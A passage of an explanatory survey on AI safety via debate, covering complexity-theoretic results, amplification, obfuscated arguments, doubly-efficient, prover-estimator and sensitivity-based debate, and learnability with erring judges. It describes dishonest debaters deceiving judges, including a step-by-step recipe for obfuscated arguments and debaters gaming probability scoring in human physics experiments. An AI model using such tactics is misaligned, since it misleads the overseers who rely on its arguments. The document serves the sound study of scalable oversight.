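| 2 | There is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) | Σ₂ᵖ | A two-round game |
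| A fixed number n | n alternations of "there is" and "for every" | Σₙᵖ | An n-round game |
| Polynomially many | The number of alternations grows with the question | PSPACE | A game of variable length |

The classes with a fixed number of moves together make up the polynomial hierarchy. Theorists believe each class contains problems that the ones before it don't, but nobody has proved this.

In the second row, a person scores answers directly and can reward good work only if they can recognise it unaided. In the third row, a critic may point out one flaw. That flaw may itself be hard to judge, so in the next row whoever gave the answer can respond to the criticism, and each later row adds another reply.

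### Why the proof survives a human judge

The proof relativises because the debaters never turn H into a polynomial. When two AI systems debate the housing plan, x and y are always 0 or 1, so the judge only has to consider one of the plan's four real versions. H may consult a person as often as its polynomial running time allows.

The second debater also exposes the lie that broke single-prover protocols. In those protocols, a prover misreported whether an oracle answers yes to an even number of 100-bit strings by lying about a single string. In a debate, Alice has to state how many yeses each half of the strings contains, and Bob picks a half for which her number is wrong. After 100 picks, one string is left, so the judge needs only one oracle query, but Bob has to know the correct number for each half.

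### What a holiday question lacks

Irving and colleagues call these results "analogies only" and don't expect practical machine learning to solve every problem in PSPACE. Based on the theorem, they hope that a weak judge need not limit what AI systems can learn from debate, and that the only limits are the models and developers' ability to train them.

"AI Safety via Debate" also gives an everyday example in which someone asks where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks.

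The theorem makes four assumptions, and this debate may not meet any of them:

1. The question is already a PSPACE problem.
2. The debaters have unlimited computing power.
3. They play optimally.
4. The judge is right about the final small question.

To turn the holiday question into a computational problem, someone has to define which of any two destinations is better. If the traveller can rank every pair correctly, a two-move debate is enough, because Bob can beat any suggestion except the best one by naming a better place. But people's preferences can be circular. A traveller who prefers Bali to Alaska, Hawaii to Bali and Alaska to Hawaii will side with whoever speaks second.

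A formal debate also has a set number of moves, after which the judge, H, picks the winner. In the holiday example, the traveller favours Bali after Bob's suggestion, Alaska after the passport objection and Bali again after Bob's reply, so the result depends on when the debate stops. Irving and colleagues would let the debate continue until one side resigns because it doubts that anything more it could say would change the judge's mind. Developers can ask judges for their opinion after each statement to measure whether statements are still changing their minds.

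Chance events cause another difficulty. Suppose the choice depends on the weather, and Alice claims that it will rain in Bali every day for a month in the dry season. Each wet day is possible, so Bob can't point to a false step, even though the whole forecast is absurd. Debate by halves works only for deterministic simulations. Fixing all the random numbers in advance restores the theorem, but Irving and colleagues doubt that real systems could learn to play that version, and they leave open how to debate such questions naturally.

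Debaters with unlimited computing power would still have to look up how long the passport office is taking this month, because that is a fact about the world. Even in the prime-counting debate, where computing is enough, Bob needs to know the true count in each half, and the theorem assumes that he does.

Optimal play matters because one mistake can lose the debate. If Bob picks the lower half in the first round, Alice's claim about it is true, so she can tell the truth from then on, and the judge accepts 7 as the number of primes. Similarly, if Bob hasn't heard of expedited passports, the traveller goes to Alaska. Even if Bob picked the correct half 99% of the time, he would get through 1,000 rounds without a mistake in only about one debate in 23,000. Irving and colleagues hope that debaters who play almost optimally would still try to be honest, but concede that this is "far from a solid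 argument".

The fourth assumption is about the judge. Irving explains that complexity models of debate usually assume a long procedure that consults people at many points and would give a safe answer if it could be run in full. Debate can skip most of the steps, but it can't improve on the procedure's answer. If the judge believes that 15 is prime, optimal play leads to the answer 7. Irving notes that Anthropic's research agenda and *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) both identify systematic human error as a weak point for debate.

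The final question may not be small, either. Bali might be the better choice because of 20 minor advantages, but a debate follows a single line of argument. If the advantages simply add up, Alice can state a total and Bob can challenge part of it, as with the primes. Irving and colleagues say it is unclear whether this works when considerations combine in more complicated ways.

### Amplification and other proposals

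Irving and colleagues came up with debate while studying amplification, another proposal for training AI on questions that people can't answer. In amplification, a person splits a question into subquestions, the AI answers those, and the person combines the answers. Developers then train the AI to give the combined answer directly, so that it can help with harder questions. For example, to count the primes below 16, the person would ask how many there are below 8 and how many from 8 to 15, then add the two counts. The AI would learn to answer each of those questions as if a person had split it again.

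Debate and amplification match two definitions of PSPACE. Debate matches the definition based on games with polynomially many moves, and amplification matches the one based on recursion of polynomial depth, where depth is the length of the chain from a question to its subquestions, their subquestions and so on. In practice, amplification requires the person to think of useful subquestions, while in a debate the opposing debater looks for the weak point. Finding the best of 1,000 destinations by comparing pairs takes a ten-round knockout tournament under amplification, but only two moves of debate, in which one debater names a destination and the other names a better one if it exists.

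Hubinger (2020), in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, extended this comparison to other proposals. The catalogue assumes a person who can solve exactly the problems in P, and AI models of unlimited power. A proposal "accesses" a class if, for every problem in the class, the person has a strategy that makes every optimally trained model answer correctly. The original list was as follows:

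| Class | Problems it contains | Proposals |
|---|---|---|
| P | Solvable in polynomial time | Imitation learning, in which the AI copies a person |
| PSPACE | Solvable with polynomial memory | Debate; amplification; recursive reward modelling, in which AI systems help people to evaluate other AI systems |
| EXP | Solvable in exponential time | Market making |
| NEXP | Yes-answers have certificates checkable in exponential time | Debate with cross-examination |
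| R | All decidable problems | Amplification with pointers; market making with pointers |

Each class contains the ones above it. These are lower bounds, so a proposal may reach a larger class than the one in its row, as amplification soon turned out to do. A commenter pointed out that the person can ask what symbol a given memory cell of a computer holds at a given time. The answer depends on the answers to a few similar questions about the previous moment. Even a time as large as 2¹⁰⁰⁰ takes only about 1,000 bits to write down, so every question is short although the chain of questions is exponentially long. Amplification therefore reaches EXP once the recursion can be that deep, and Hubinger accepted the correction.

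In debate with cross-examination, a debater can question copies of the opponent from earlier in the debate, which don't know what has happened since. This prevents a debater from exploiting ambiguity. Suppose Alice defends her count of 7 primes up to 15 by claiming 6 primes "up to 13" and 1 prime "from 13 to 15". Each claim is true if its range includes 13, but together they count 13 twice. Whichever claim Bob challenges, Alice can say that 13 belongs in that range. With cross-examination, Bob can first ask a copy of Alice which range includes 13, and then challenge the other one.

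Cross-examination also lets Alice commit to a solution far too large to write down, which is how debate reaches NEXP. Suppose a short program describes a formula with 2¹⁰⁰ variables, and Alice claims that the formula is satisfiable. Bob chooses a clause that her solution fails to satisfy and asks for the value of each variable in it, putting each question to a separate copy of Alice. No copy knows Bob's other questions, so the copies can't adjust their answers to fit the clause, as a single Alice could once she saw which clause Bob had chosen. The judge only has to check that one clause.

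Market making uses one model to predict what a person will conclude and another to look for an argument that would change the prediction. At the optimum, there is no such argument. Hubinger's proofs for R add pointers, which are short names for texts of any length, much like web links. To find out whether a long computation ends in "accept", the person works through one step, stores the new memory contents behind a pointer, and relies on the model for the rest. If the computation is one step from the end, the person can check the result directly, so an optimal model must be right about it. The model must then also be right about computations two steps from the end, and so on.

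### Is a larger class good news?

One commenter on Hubinger's catalogue argued that it is bad news because, in practice, nobody can build machines that solve problems outside P, so nobody can build the optimal models in these proofs. If the arguments for a proposal's safety cover only optimal models, they don't apply to any system that people will train.

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, replied that polynomial time stands in for whatever the person can do. On that reading, the commenter's premise becomes the claim that machines can't solve problems that people can't, which is much less plausible. Shah added that P doesn't literally describe what people can do. Shah can solve satisfiability problems with fewer than ten clauses, even though satisfiability is NP-complete, and can't multiply a trillion numbers, even though that is in P. Complexity classes describe how the time and memory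 needed grow with the size of the problem, whereas a person has a fixed amount of both.

Hubinger agreed that the proofs are "something like analogies" that indicate how powerful each proposal is in theory. Hubinger also accepted that arguments about optimal models may not apply to real ones, and concluded that researchers need guarantees that hold for models that are not optimal.

Shah is right about the literal reading, but the commenter's objection doesn't depend on it. For every class, the proofs assume a model that never makes a mistake, which is harder to achieve for larger classes. The results for R require a model that is right about computations of any length, which no finite machine can be. Imitation learning reaches only the smallest class in the table, but developers can probably get much closer to its optimum than to those of the other proposals, so a proposal's class doesn't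 measure its safety.

Shah found the proof for debate more persuasive than the proofs for amplification and market making because its debaters narrow down a disagreement until the judge can settle it, which is also how people hope real debates will reward honesty. In the other proofs, a person carries out a computer program one step at a time, and nobody expects to use amplification or market making that way.

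### How much of the debate does the judge have to read?

A debate with polynomially many moves may still be much too long for a person to read. *Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions* (Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues, 1995) proves that a judge who reads only a constant number of randomly chosen bits of the debate can decide any PSPACE problem with a limited chance of error. However, the judge may read the question itself freely, and the proof depends on encodings that spread any lie over the whole transcript, much as sum-check does. Such encodings are hard to combine with a human oracle.

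Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, count the bits that the judge reads of both the question and the transcript. They call the smallest sufficient number the debate query complexity of a problem. Their method leaves even the judge's own calculation to the debaters:

1. Alice and Bob hold an ordinary debate.
2. The judge would now calculate who won. Alice does this instead, and writes down the output of every logic gate in the calculation.
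3. If Alice has made a false claim, Bob points to a gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs.
4. The judge reads Bob's pointer, looks up that gate's output and its two inputs, and checks them.

If the calculation has m gates, Bob's pointer is log₂ m bits long and the judge reads log₂ m + 3 bits in total. For a million gates, the judge reads 23 bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also call this "cross-examination", although it doesn't involve questioning copies of a debater.

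The main theorem is that a number of bits proportional to log n is enough for exactly the problems in PSPACE/poly. This class contains everything in PSPACE, plus problems that a computer can solve with polynomial memory if it also gets a helpful polynomial-length string that depends only on the input's size.

The judge can't do much better. A judge who reads k bits, choosing each based on the earlier ones, can reach fewer than 2ᵏ different positions across all possible inputs. If the answer can depend on any of a million input bits, the judge needs to read at least 20. Letting the judge toss coins and be wrong up to a third of the time lowers this minimum by only about three bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that a million-bit input takes around 20 queries however complex the problem is. This slightly oversimplifies, because a judge's calculation with n³ gates, where n is the input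 length, would take 63 queries, though that is still very few.

The theorem means that judges don't have to read transcripts as long as the computations behind them. But the number of bits read is a poor measure of human effort. A person can read 23 bits in seconds, while a lawyer may need an hour to give a one-bit answer on whether a contract clause is fair. If the judge has to consult a person as part of the calculation, Bob can point to one of those consultations, and someone must then read the whole question and answer it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list the effect of such consultations on the number of queries as an open problem.

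The method also requires everyone to know the judge's calculation gate by gate. Nobody has such a description of human judgement, so Alice can't write out the steps by which a traveller decides that Bali is better than Alaska. The count also doesn't include the time it takes to turn an informal question into a formal one.

A judge who reads so little also depends entirely on Bob to find the faulty gate. In the theorem, Bob has unlimited computing power and always finds it. If a real Bob overlooks one bad gate among a million, nothing else the judge reads will reveal it. A cautious developer might therefore pay judges to read far more than the minimum.

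## What changes when the debaters' computing power is limited

By the PSPACE theorem, the debater with the right answer always has a winning move. But finding that move can take far more computing power than any real AI system has.

Suppose two debaters are asked whether a certain 617-digit number is prime. It is the product of two large primes, and both debaters know it isn't prime because a fast test can show that a number has factors without finding them. Alice says it is prime anyway. She claims that there is no factor in the lower half of the possible range and none in the upper half, and Bob has to pick the half where she is lying, which becomes the range for the next round. Picking correctly every time would lead him to a factor, but nobody can factor numbers of this size, so he has to guess. After about 1,000 rounds one candidate is left, the judge finds that it doesn't divide the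 number, and Alice wins. She needed almost no computing to tell a lie that Bob would have needed an impossible amount to refute.

Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, give a similar example but don't consider it a serious threat. Bob could show the judge a proof that the fast test is reliable, and might persuade the judge that a flaw in that proof would be much easier to find than a factor. Barnes and Christiano are more worried about arguments in ordinary language, where they had seen the same problem occur without any cryptography.

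### Barnes's physics debates

On the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2026, Irving recalled hiring Elizabeth Barnes at OpenAI to test debate with people instead of AI systems. The debaters argued about physics problems before judges who knew too little physics to solve them. Whenever dishonest debaters found a winning trick, the researchers changed the rules and tried again.

Some debaters steered the discussion away from their weak points, so the researchers made both sides state explicit claims and then debate one of them. Others exploited the scoring. If a claim has a 98% chance of being true, a debater who puts it at 99.99% will look better than an honest opponent 98% of the time. The researchers therefore replaced winning and losing with a score that rewards accurate probabilities.

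They found no rule that stopped obfuscated arguments. These are false arguments of many steps, in which both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong but neither can find the flaw. Barnes and Christiano give a general recipe for making them, which is easiest to see in formal logic. Suppose Alice wants to defend a false answer F:

1. She picks a statement A that is about 50% likely to be true and that neither debater can settle.
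2. She defends F with two claims, "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of them is false. If A is true, the second is false, and if A is false, the first is.
3. She defends each of the two claims in the same way, using a new uncertain statement each time.

Each round doubles the number of claims, so there are 1,024 after ten rounds. After every round, exactly one claim is false. To find it, Bob would have to settle ten statements that Alice chose because neither she nor Bob could settle them.

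Theorists, including Irving, had already pointed out that optimal play might be too hard to compute. The new finding was that people could create such situations in natural language, apparently for every physics question in the study. The project was small and exploratory, and the researchers had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws in the arguments.

### One false step in a thousand

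Suppose Alice's argument has 1,000 steps, all of which must hold, and one is false. Neither debater knows which. Bob points to a step at random, and the judge examines it. In 999 debates out of 1,000 the step is sound, so the judge sees only a failed objection and Bob loses, even though he is right about the conclusion. Training then rewards Alice for writing more arguments like this one.

Repeating the debate is a poor remedy. Bob would need about 3,000 random picks for a 95% chance of hitting the false step, while checking every step once takes only 1,000 checks. Heavier penalties for a debater who is caught don't help much either, because a judge who wrongly rejects 1% of sound steps would penalise an honest Alice about ten times as often as a random pick would expose a dishonest one.

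The judge could instead side with Bob whenever Bob says there must be a flaw somewhere. But then a dishonest Bob could defeat any long argument, including a correct one, by saying the same thing. Whether Bob is honest or not, the judge sees a long argument, a step that seems fine, and a critic who insists that some other step is probably wrong.

The judge also can't assume that honest arguments will be short. When Barnes and Christiano wrote out honest arguments for two physics questions, each had around 30 claims when it was less than half complete. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest side on a single claim. Bob's failure to find a flaw would be evidence for Alice if he could be expected to find any flaw that existed. But that isn't always true, and even when it is, Alice may know it only from long experience with similar problems, which she can't turn into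 an argument.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the debaters are limited to polynomial time, a judge can trust only conclusions in the class MA. MA is much like NP, except that the checker may toss coins and may have a small chance of error. In practice, this limits the judge to conclusions whose supporting arguments are short enough for a debater to write out and check in full, whereas the original theorem covered arguments of exponential length. Much expert knowledge doesn't meet this condition. For example, an experienced physicist may be justifiably 90% sure of an answer but cannot write down, in any reasonable time, an argument that a layperson could check step by step.

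### Doubly-efficient debate

One repair accepts that limit and makes the most of it. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, require Alice to write out everything:

1. Everyone has the instructions for a computation, and some of its steps call for a human judgement. Alice carries out the computation and records every step, predicting what a person would say wherever the instructions call for a judgement.
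2. Bob carries out the same computation and points to a step that Alice got wrong.
3. The judge checks only that step, asking a person if necessary.

Alice can't obfuscate, because Bob can check every step himself. The honest debater wins even if the opponent has unlimited computing power. If the computation has T steps and each question to a person is l symbols long, the costs are as follows, leaving out constants:

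| | Cost |
|---|---|
| Computing time for each honest debater | T log T |
| Computing time for the judge | l log T |
| Human judgements | A fixed number, however large T is |

The protocol is called "doubly efficient" because the honest debater and the judge each have a manageable amount of work. It also works if Alice has to come up with the plan herself, as long as a person could verify the plan by checking a long written justification.

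People don't always give the same answer to the same question, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also give a version of debate for uncertain judgements. Their example is a review of studies on whether caffeine helps college students learn. The instructions exclude studies with clear methodological flaws, and Alice excludes one on the grounds that 75% of people would say it has such a flaw. If Bob disputes the figure, the judge asks many people whether the study has such a flaw, and Alice wins if the share who say yes is close enough to 75%. If Bob doesn't object, the debaters draw the answer at random, with a 75% chance of yes, and continue. Each debater supplies half of the randomness, so neither can control the result.

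Small errors can now add up. Alice could misstate 1,000 probabilities by 0.1% each, too little for anyone to notice, and change the result. The theorem therefore requires the computation to be K-Lipschitz, meaning that if the probability of each answer changes by at most δ, the probability of the final result changes by less than Kδ. The number of human judgements needed grows with K².

This condition excludes some ordinary tasks. Suppose a plan passes only if reviewers answer yes to all of 1,000 questions. Lowering the probability of each yes from 100% to 99.9% reduces the plan's chance of passing from 100% to 37%, so K is at least 632. K² is then about 400,000, and asking all 1,000 questions would require far fewer answers. Even when K is 1, the published protocol has the judge collect about 20 million answers to settle one dispute, though a tighter analysis could presumably reduce that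 number.

The main limitation is that the honest side must be able to carry out the whole computation in steps that a person could judge. A programmer working under these rules would have to document every part of the code thoroughly enough to answer any plausible criticism in advance. Debate was supposed to avoid this by letting the debaters go into detail only where they disagree.

### Human intuition and machine intuition

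An AI system's own reasoning may be much shorter than any version of it that people can check. Suppose a model has learned from millions of examples which molecules make good drugs. It reaches a conclusion in 1,000 steps, but each step relies on an intuition that no person shares. If justifying each intuition in terms people can judge takes 1,000 steps, the complete argument has a million steps.

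Researchers model this situation with two oracles. H stands for human judgement and D for the intuition the debaters acquired in training. Either may answer "don't know", but D can answer every question that H can. Any answer from D can be expanded into a longer series of steps that relies only on H.

The obvious way to save work is for Alice to write down her 1,000 steps, let Bob choose one, and expand only that one. This takes 2,000 steps instead of a million. With k layers of intuition, each resting on the one below, it takes 1,000k steps instead of 1,000ᵏ.

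But D's "don't know" answers give Alice a new way to lie. She can build her argument from questions that neither debater's intuition can settle, and make up the answers so that just one is wrong. Bob then doesn't know which step to choose. He would need all 1,000 steps expanded to be sure of catching her, which takes a million steps again.

One attempted repair lets Bob test whether Alice can answer the kind of question she relies on. In the factoring debate, he could multiply two primes of his own and ask a fresh copy of Alice to factor the result. Since he knows the factors, he can expose a false answer. However, the copy might recognise the test and admit it doesn't know, unless Bob's number looks exactly like the original. For some puzzles based on cryptographic hash functions, producing a puzzle together with its solution is also intractable, so Bob couldn't prepare a test. Nobody has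 worked out which questions allow this method.

### Prover-estimator debate

A better repair relieves Bob of the need to find the flaw. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, introduced a protocol in which the debaters have different jobs. Alice, the prover, makes an argument, and Bob, the estimator, only says how likely its parts are to be true:

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob states how likely he thinks each answer is.
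2. Alice splits her claim into a few subclaims that together settle it.
3. Bob assigns probabilities to the subclaims.
4. Alice picks a subclaim whose probability she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low.
5. They repeat steps 2 to 4 with that subclaim until it is simple enough for a person to judge.

In each round, Alice gains points if Bob's new probabilities are inconsistent with his previous one in the direction she predicted, and loses points if they are inconsistent in the other direction. Bob loses whatever Alice gains. In the last round, a human judgement replaces Bob's new probabilities. Later rounds carry more points, so that if Bob lies at the start, he loses more when the lie is exposed than he gained earlier.

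The argument with one false step in 1,000 shows why this helps. Bob says that exactly one step is false and that each step is 99.9% likely to be true. Alice has to pick a step and call his 99.9% too high or too low. If she says "too low", she gains 0.001 points when the step is true and loses 0.999 when it is false. On average, in 1,000 debates she gains 0.999 points from the true steps and loses 0.999 on the false one, which leaves her at zero. Saying "too high" also averages zero. Bob admits that he doesn't know where the flaw is, and Alice can't take advantage of this because she doesn't know either.

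Now suppose that all 1,000 steps are true and a dishonest Bob gives the same probabilities. Alice can truthfully say "too low" every time, but she gains only 0.001 points per debate. Such a small difference in score between an honest Alice and a dishonest one would be hard to detect in training. The protocol therefore works well only for arguments that don't depend so heavily on each part.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) calls such arguments stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the answer they lead to is wrong with probability at most ρε, however the errors are correlated. The 2025 version defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities, and its main theorem contained an error that three new co-authors found and fixed.

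A majority vote can be quite stable. Suppose a drug counts as effective if most of 99 studies support it, and 66 do. To reverse the result, someone would have to overturn at least 17 of the 66, or about a quarter, so ρ is about 4. If all 99 studies had to support the drug, overturning any one would be enough, and ρ would be 99.

The theorem has two parts. Let d be the depth of the argument, meaning the number of times Alice splits a claim:

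> If Alice knows the right answers and has a ρ-stable argument, her average score is at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever Bob does.

> For any Alice, there is a Bob who keeps her average score to at most (her share of correct answers)/ρ^(d+1) + η.

The quantity η is a margin of error that Bob can shrink by using more computing power. The second part doesn't require stability, so unstable arguments make the protocol less useful but don't let a dishonest Alice win. An honest Alice whose only argument is unstable may well lose. The protocol allows this because it provides no way to distinguish her from a liar.

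It follows that Alice will answer correctly with a probability above 1 − 5ε if three conditions hold:

- Nearly all the questions have stable arguments, and Alice can answer every subclaim in them.
- The margin η is small enough, namely ε/ρ^(d+1).
- Training reaches an approximate Stackelberg equilibrium with Alice leading. In such an equilibrium Alice chooses the best strategy she can, knowing that Bob will see it and respond as well as he can.

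For this reason, Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice.

### How much more computing does the estimator need?

Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe Bob's computing needs as comparable to Alice's. More precisely, if Alice splits each claim into q subclaims and the question is n symbols long, Bob may need to consult Alice's strategy up to this many times, ignoring constants:

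> q × 2³^q × n × d² / η²

The exponential factor appears because Bob has to consider every combination of true and false subclaims, so q must be small. An argument of 1,000 steps would have to be broken into about ten rounds of two subclaims each.

The other factors can also be large. Suppose each claim depends on a majority of five subclaims, all of them true, and the argument is three levels deep. Then ρ is 5/3. If ε is 1%, so that Alice answers correctly more than 95% of the time, the formula gives nearly 900 billion times n. This is an upper limit, so a Bob that needs less computation may exist. Theorists would consider the overhead modest because it grows only in proportion to the length of the question once the other quantities are fixed, but it is too large for a developer to run.

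The proof also shows that a suitable Bob exists without giving a practical way to find him. It constructs him through an imaginary training process that repeatedly looks for a test Alice could use to distinguish his probabilities from the truth, and adjusts the probabilities until no such test remains. Each adjustment requires the true answers, which may take an exponential amount of computation to obtain, so real training would have to find Bob in some other way.

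Bob must also know what Alice knows. In the comments on the 2025 announcement, a reader asked what would happen if Alice knew where the flaw was and Bob didn't. Irving replied that the theory assumes both have the same learned intuitions, as two copies of one model would. If Alice were a stronger model, she could make arguments that Bob couldn't defend against.

### What sensitivity measures

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a simpler protocol for the same stable arguments. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says whether each is true. Bob first checks whether her conclusion is too sensitive to mistakes in the subclaims, and if it is, Alice loses. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities that depend on the structure of the argument, and they continue with that one. A person judges the last subclaim.

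The measure that Bob uses is called fractional block sensitivity, and it turns out to be the same quantity as the stability parameter ρ. To calculate it:

1. Find every set of subclaims such that reversing Alice's answers to all of them would reverse her conclusion.
2. Give each subclaim a weight of zero or more, so that the weights in each of those sets add up to at least 1.
3. Make the total weight as small as possible. That total is ρ.

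Bob then picks each subclaim with probability equal to its weight divided by ρ. If Alice's conclusion is false, the subclaims she lied about must form one of the sets in step 1, because correcting them would reverse the conclusion. Their weights add up to at least 1, so Bob picks a subclaim she lied about with probability at least 1/ρ. He needs to understand how the conclusion depends on the subclaims, but not which of them are false.

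In the drug example, Bob gives each of the 66 supporting studies a weight of 1/17, for a total of 66/17, or about 3.9. If the majority doesn't support the drug, at least 17 of the 66 claims are false, so checking one at random has a chance of at least 17/66, or about 26%, of finding a false claim.

If the argument is d levels deep, Bob has to hit a lie at every level, so his chance is at least 1/ρᵈ, and about ρᵈ debates are enough to give him a good chance of catching Alice. Checking everything would take qᵈ judgements. This is the difference for arguments with 99 subclaims at each of three levels:

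| How the subclaims support the conclusion | ρ | ρ³ |
|---|---|---|
| One true subclaim is enough | 1 | 1 |
| Most must be true, and Alice says 66 are | 3.9 | 59 |
| Most must be true, and Alice says 50 are | 50 | 125,000 |
| All 99 must be true | 99 | 970,299 |

In the second row, about 175 debates, each requiring one human judgement, give Bob a 95% chance of exposing a false conclusion. Checking everything would take nearly a million judgements. In the last row, debate requires no fewer judgements than checking everything.

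Li and colleagues' protocol also has stronger guarantees than prover-estimator debate, which works only on average over many questions and needs a Bob suited to the particular Alice he faces. In the new protocol, honesty is each debater's best strategy on every question, whatever the other does. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable, because neither debater has to adapt to the other's latest strategy.

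They also prove that the protocol is close to the best possible. If a checker can learn about human judgement only by asking questions, it needs roughly ρᵈ questions to tell reliably whether an argument's conclusion holds. This bound applies to any argument whose sensitivity is at least ρ at every step and whose final questions are all different. The count includes Bob's own predictions of what people would say, so the bound doesn't contradict the result for doubly-efficient debate, where the judge asks very little because Bob has worked through everything.

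The argument with one false step in 1,000 therefore needs about 1,000 checks under any set of rules, as long as human judgement remains a black box. Li and colleagues see two possible ways around the limit. A protocol might use Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice, or researchers might relax the black-box assumption, for instance by finding structure in how people judge. They consider it implausible that anyone could drop the assumption entirely, as the proof of IP = PSPACE does for ordinary programs.

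### Which questions have stable arguments?

Irving told 80,000 Hours that "we don't have a good solution to this problem". He thinks obfuscated arguments will probably also affect amplification and every other form of scalable oversight once AI systems do work that people can't reliably supervise.

Barnes was impressed by the mathematics of prover-estimator debate but commented on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post that the result shouldn't change anyone's mind much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. In Barnes's view, the protocol doesn't solve the original examples. The difficulty in the physics debates was telling honest arguments with many essential steps from dishonest ones, and the protocol rejects both. Irving agreed that the result shouldn't change minds much.

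As with the robust computations that a single prover can handle, the most promising questions are those that a clear majority of the evidence settles, such as whether the research literature supports a drug. The rule for drawing a conclusion from the evidence must also be right. If all 66 supportive studies relied on the same faulty survey, the drug might not work even if each study reported its results accurately.

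An honest debater can sometimes make an argument more stable by adding evidence. A programmer who can't prove that some code is correct can supply many overlapping tests, so that the case for the code doesn't depend on any one of them. Barnes suggested that the honest debaters in the physics experiments might have done better by relying more on independent lines of evidence. But nobody has measured how often such arguments exist, and it isn't clear that a judge could tell whether pieces of evidence are independent.

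Mathematical proofs are unstable, because one false step invalidates them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest handing mathematical subclaims to a proof checker such as Lean and using debate for the rest. This would work if every important question either had a formal statement or rested on plentiful evidence. Some safety questions seem to have neither. Suppose an AI agent has taken 10,000 actions on a company's network, and the overseer wants to know whether all of them were harmless. A single harmful action would make the answer no, so an argument that they were all harmless has 10,000 essential steps. A proof checker can't verify those steps, because "harmless" has no definition it could use.

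## Judges who err and debaters who must learn

The theorems about debate apply to players who already play well and a judge who answers the final small question correctly. Developers start with neither, so they have to train the debaters on the verdicts of a person, or a model that imitates people, and a clever argument can mislead either one. The theorems also cover only who wins a debate, but a debater can affect its audience in other ways.

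### Can debaters learn to win?

A proof that a winning strategy exists doesn't show that training will find it. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, treat the training itself as a mathematical problem. In their model, each round goes as follows:

1. A yes-or-no question arrives, and a debater called the Proposer predicts the answer.
2. The Proposer and an opponent, the Responder, take turns making a fixed number of arguments.
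3. The judge reads the arguments and gives a verdict.

The judge follows some rule, and the correct answer to a question is the one that the Proposer can defend under that rule against every reply. The debaters know a set of rules that the judge might be following, but not which one. They see only the verdicts, not the correct answers, and a verdict can be wrong if a debater argued badly. Lechner and colleagues count a round as a mistake if the Proposer predicted the wrong answer.

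Earlier theory scores each debater by how often it wins, which can be a poor target for training. A Responder facing an opponent who is always right and argues perfectly will lose every debate, so a Responder that never objects is as good as any other when judged by its worst case. Lechner and colleagues give an example in which the Proposer has a 25% chance of starting with a wrong answer and a weak argument, and a Responder that never objects lets the Proposer keep that answer forever. The remedy is to count only the losses the Responder could have avoided. The Responder then has to object whenever it can win, and in the same example the debaters make at most 1.5 mistakes on average.

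This doesn't always work. In another example, one question keeps coming back, and the judge answers it correctly whatever the debaters say. All the other questions are new, and their correct answer is no. On each new question, the Proposer can guarantee a verdict of no only by opening with the right one of two arguments, and earlier rounds don't indicate which.

Cooperating debaters make at most one mistake here, because they answer no to every new question and learn the answer to the recurring one from its first verdict. If the debaters are opponents, the Responder wins whenever the Proposer opens with the wrong argument, so even the best Proposer may lose half its debates. A Proposer that tosses a coin every time the recurring question comes up also loses at most half on average. By the worst-case standard it is as good as the best Proposer, but if only that question comes up, it will be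 wrong half the time forever.

This example shows that worst-case competition doesn't force opposed debaters to learn. Lechner and colleagues describe learning as impossible for these debaters, but their theorem doesn't prove that. A Proposer that remembered the verdict on the recurring question would have an equally good worst case and would make at most one mistake. Lechner and colleagues suggest that developers explore training with cooperating debaters. But the cooperating debaters in their model share the goal of finding the right answer, whereas Irving and colleagues proposed debate for systems whose goals nobody can take for granted.

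Lechner and colleagues also doubt that computing power is AI's main advantage over people. They appeal to the extended Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a Turing machine, or a quantum version of one, can efficiently simulate any computer that physics allows. If so, AI systems are unlikely to solve the worst instances of NP-hard problems quickly, let alone PSPACE-hard ones. When a system seems to solve an NP-hard problem, as AlphaFold does in predicting protein shapes, it has probably learned something about the instances that occur in nature. On this view, AI systems will outdo people mainly by learning facts about the world that people haven't learned.

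This is a good reason not to picture future AI systems as PSPACE solvers, but it doesn't rule out a large computational advantage within polynomial time. The model also captures only part of the idea. Its debaters have to learn the judge's rule, and some line of argument always convinces the judge of the truth. But a system that had learned from millions of patients that a drug damages the liver might have no such argument.

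### What a wrong verdict costs

The judge in this model may also break its own rule in some verdicts. Let d be the number of mistakes that the best cooperating debaters might have to make if every verdict follows the rule. For every d, Lechner and colleagues construct a case in which k wrong verdicts force a number of mistakes proportional to d times k.

In this case, the same question comes up in every round, and there are 4d possible arguments. If the correct answer is no, the judge always says no. If it is yes, exactly one of the arguments convinces the judge, and the debaters don't know which. Each debate has room for two arguments. With d = 25 there are 100 arguments, so the debaters can try them all in 50 debates. If they alternate between answering yes and no, they make 25 mistakes in those 50 debates.

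Suppose the judge wrongly says no the first ten times it hears the convincing argument. Debaters who know that up to ten verdicts may be wrong have to try every argument 11 times, which takes 550 debates. At least half of any fixed sequence of answers they give in the meantime could be wrong, so ten wrong verdicts can lead to 275 mistakes. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the correct answer after each guess, ten wrong labels would add only about ten mistakes, plus a term that grows more slowly.

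This case is deliberately bad, because all the wrong verdicts fall on the one argument that matters. But a judge who gets the same argument wrong every time is quite realistic, because people's errors often follow a pattern. Lechner and colleagues also prove that no case can be much worse, since cooperating debaters who randomise can always keep their expected number of mistakes to 16dk or fewer.

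### Random and systematic error

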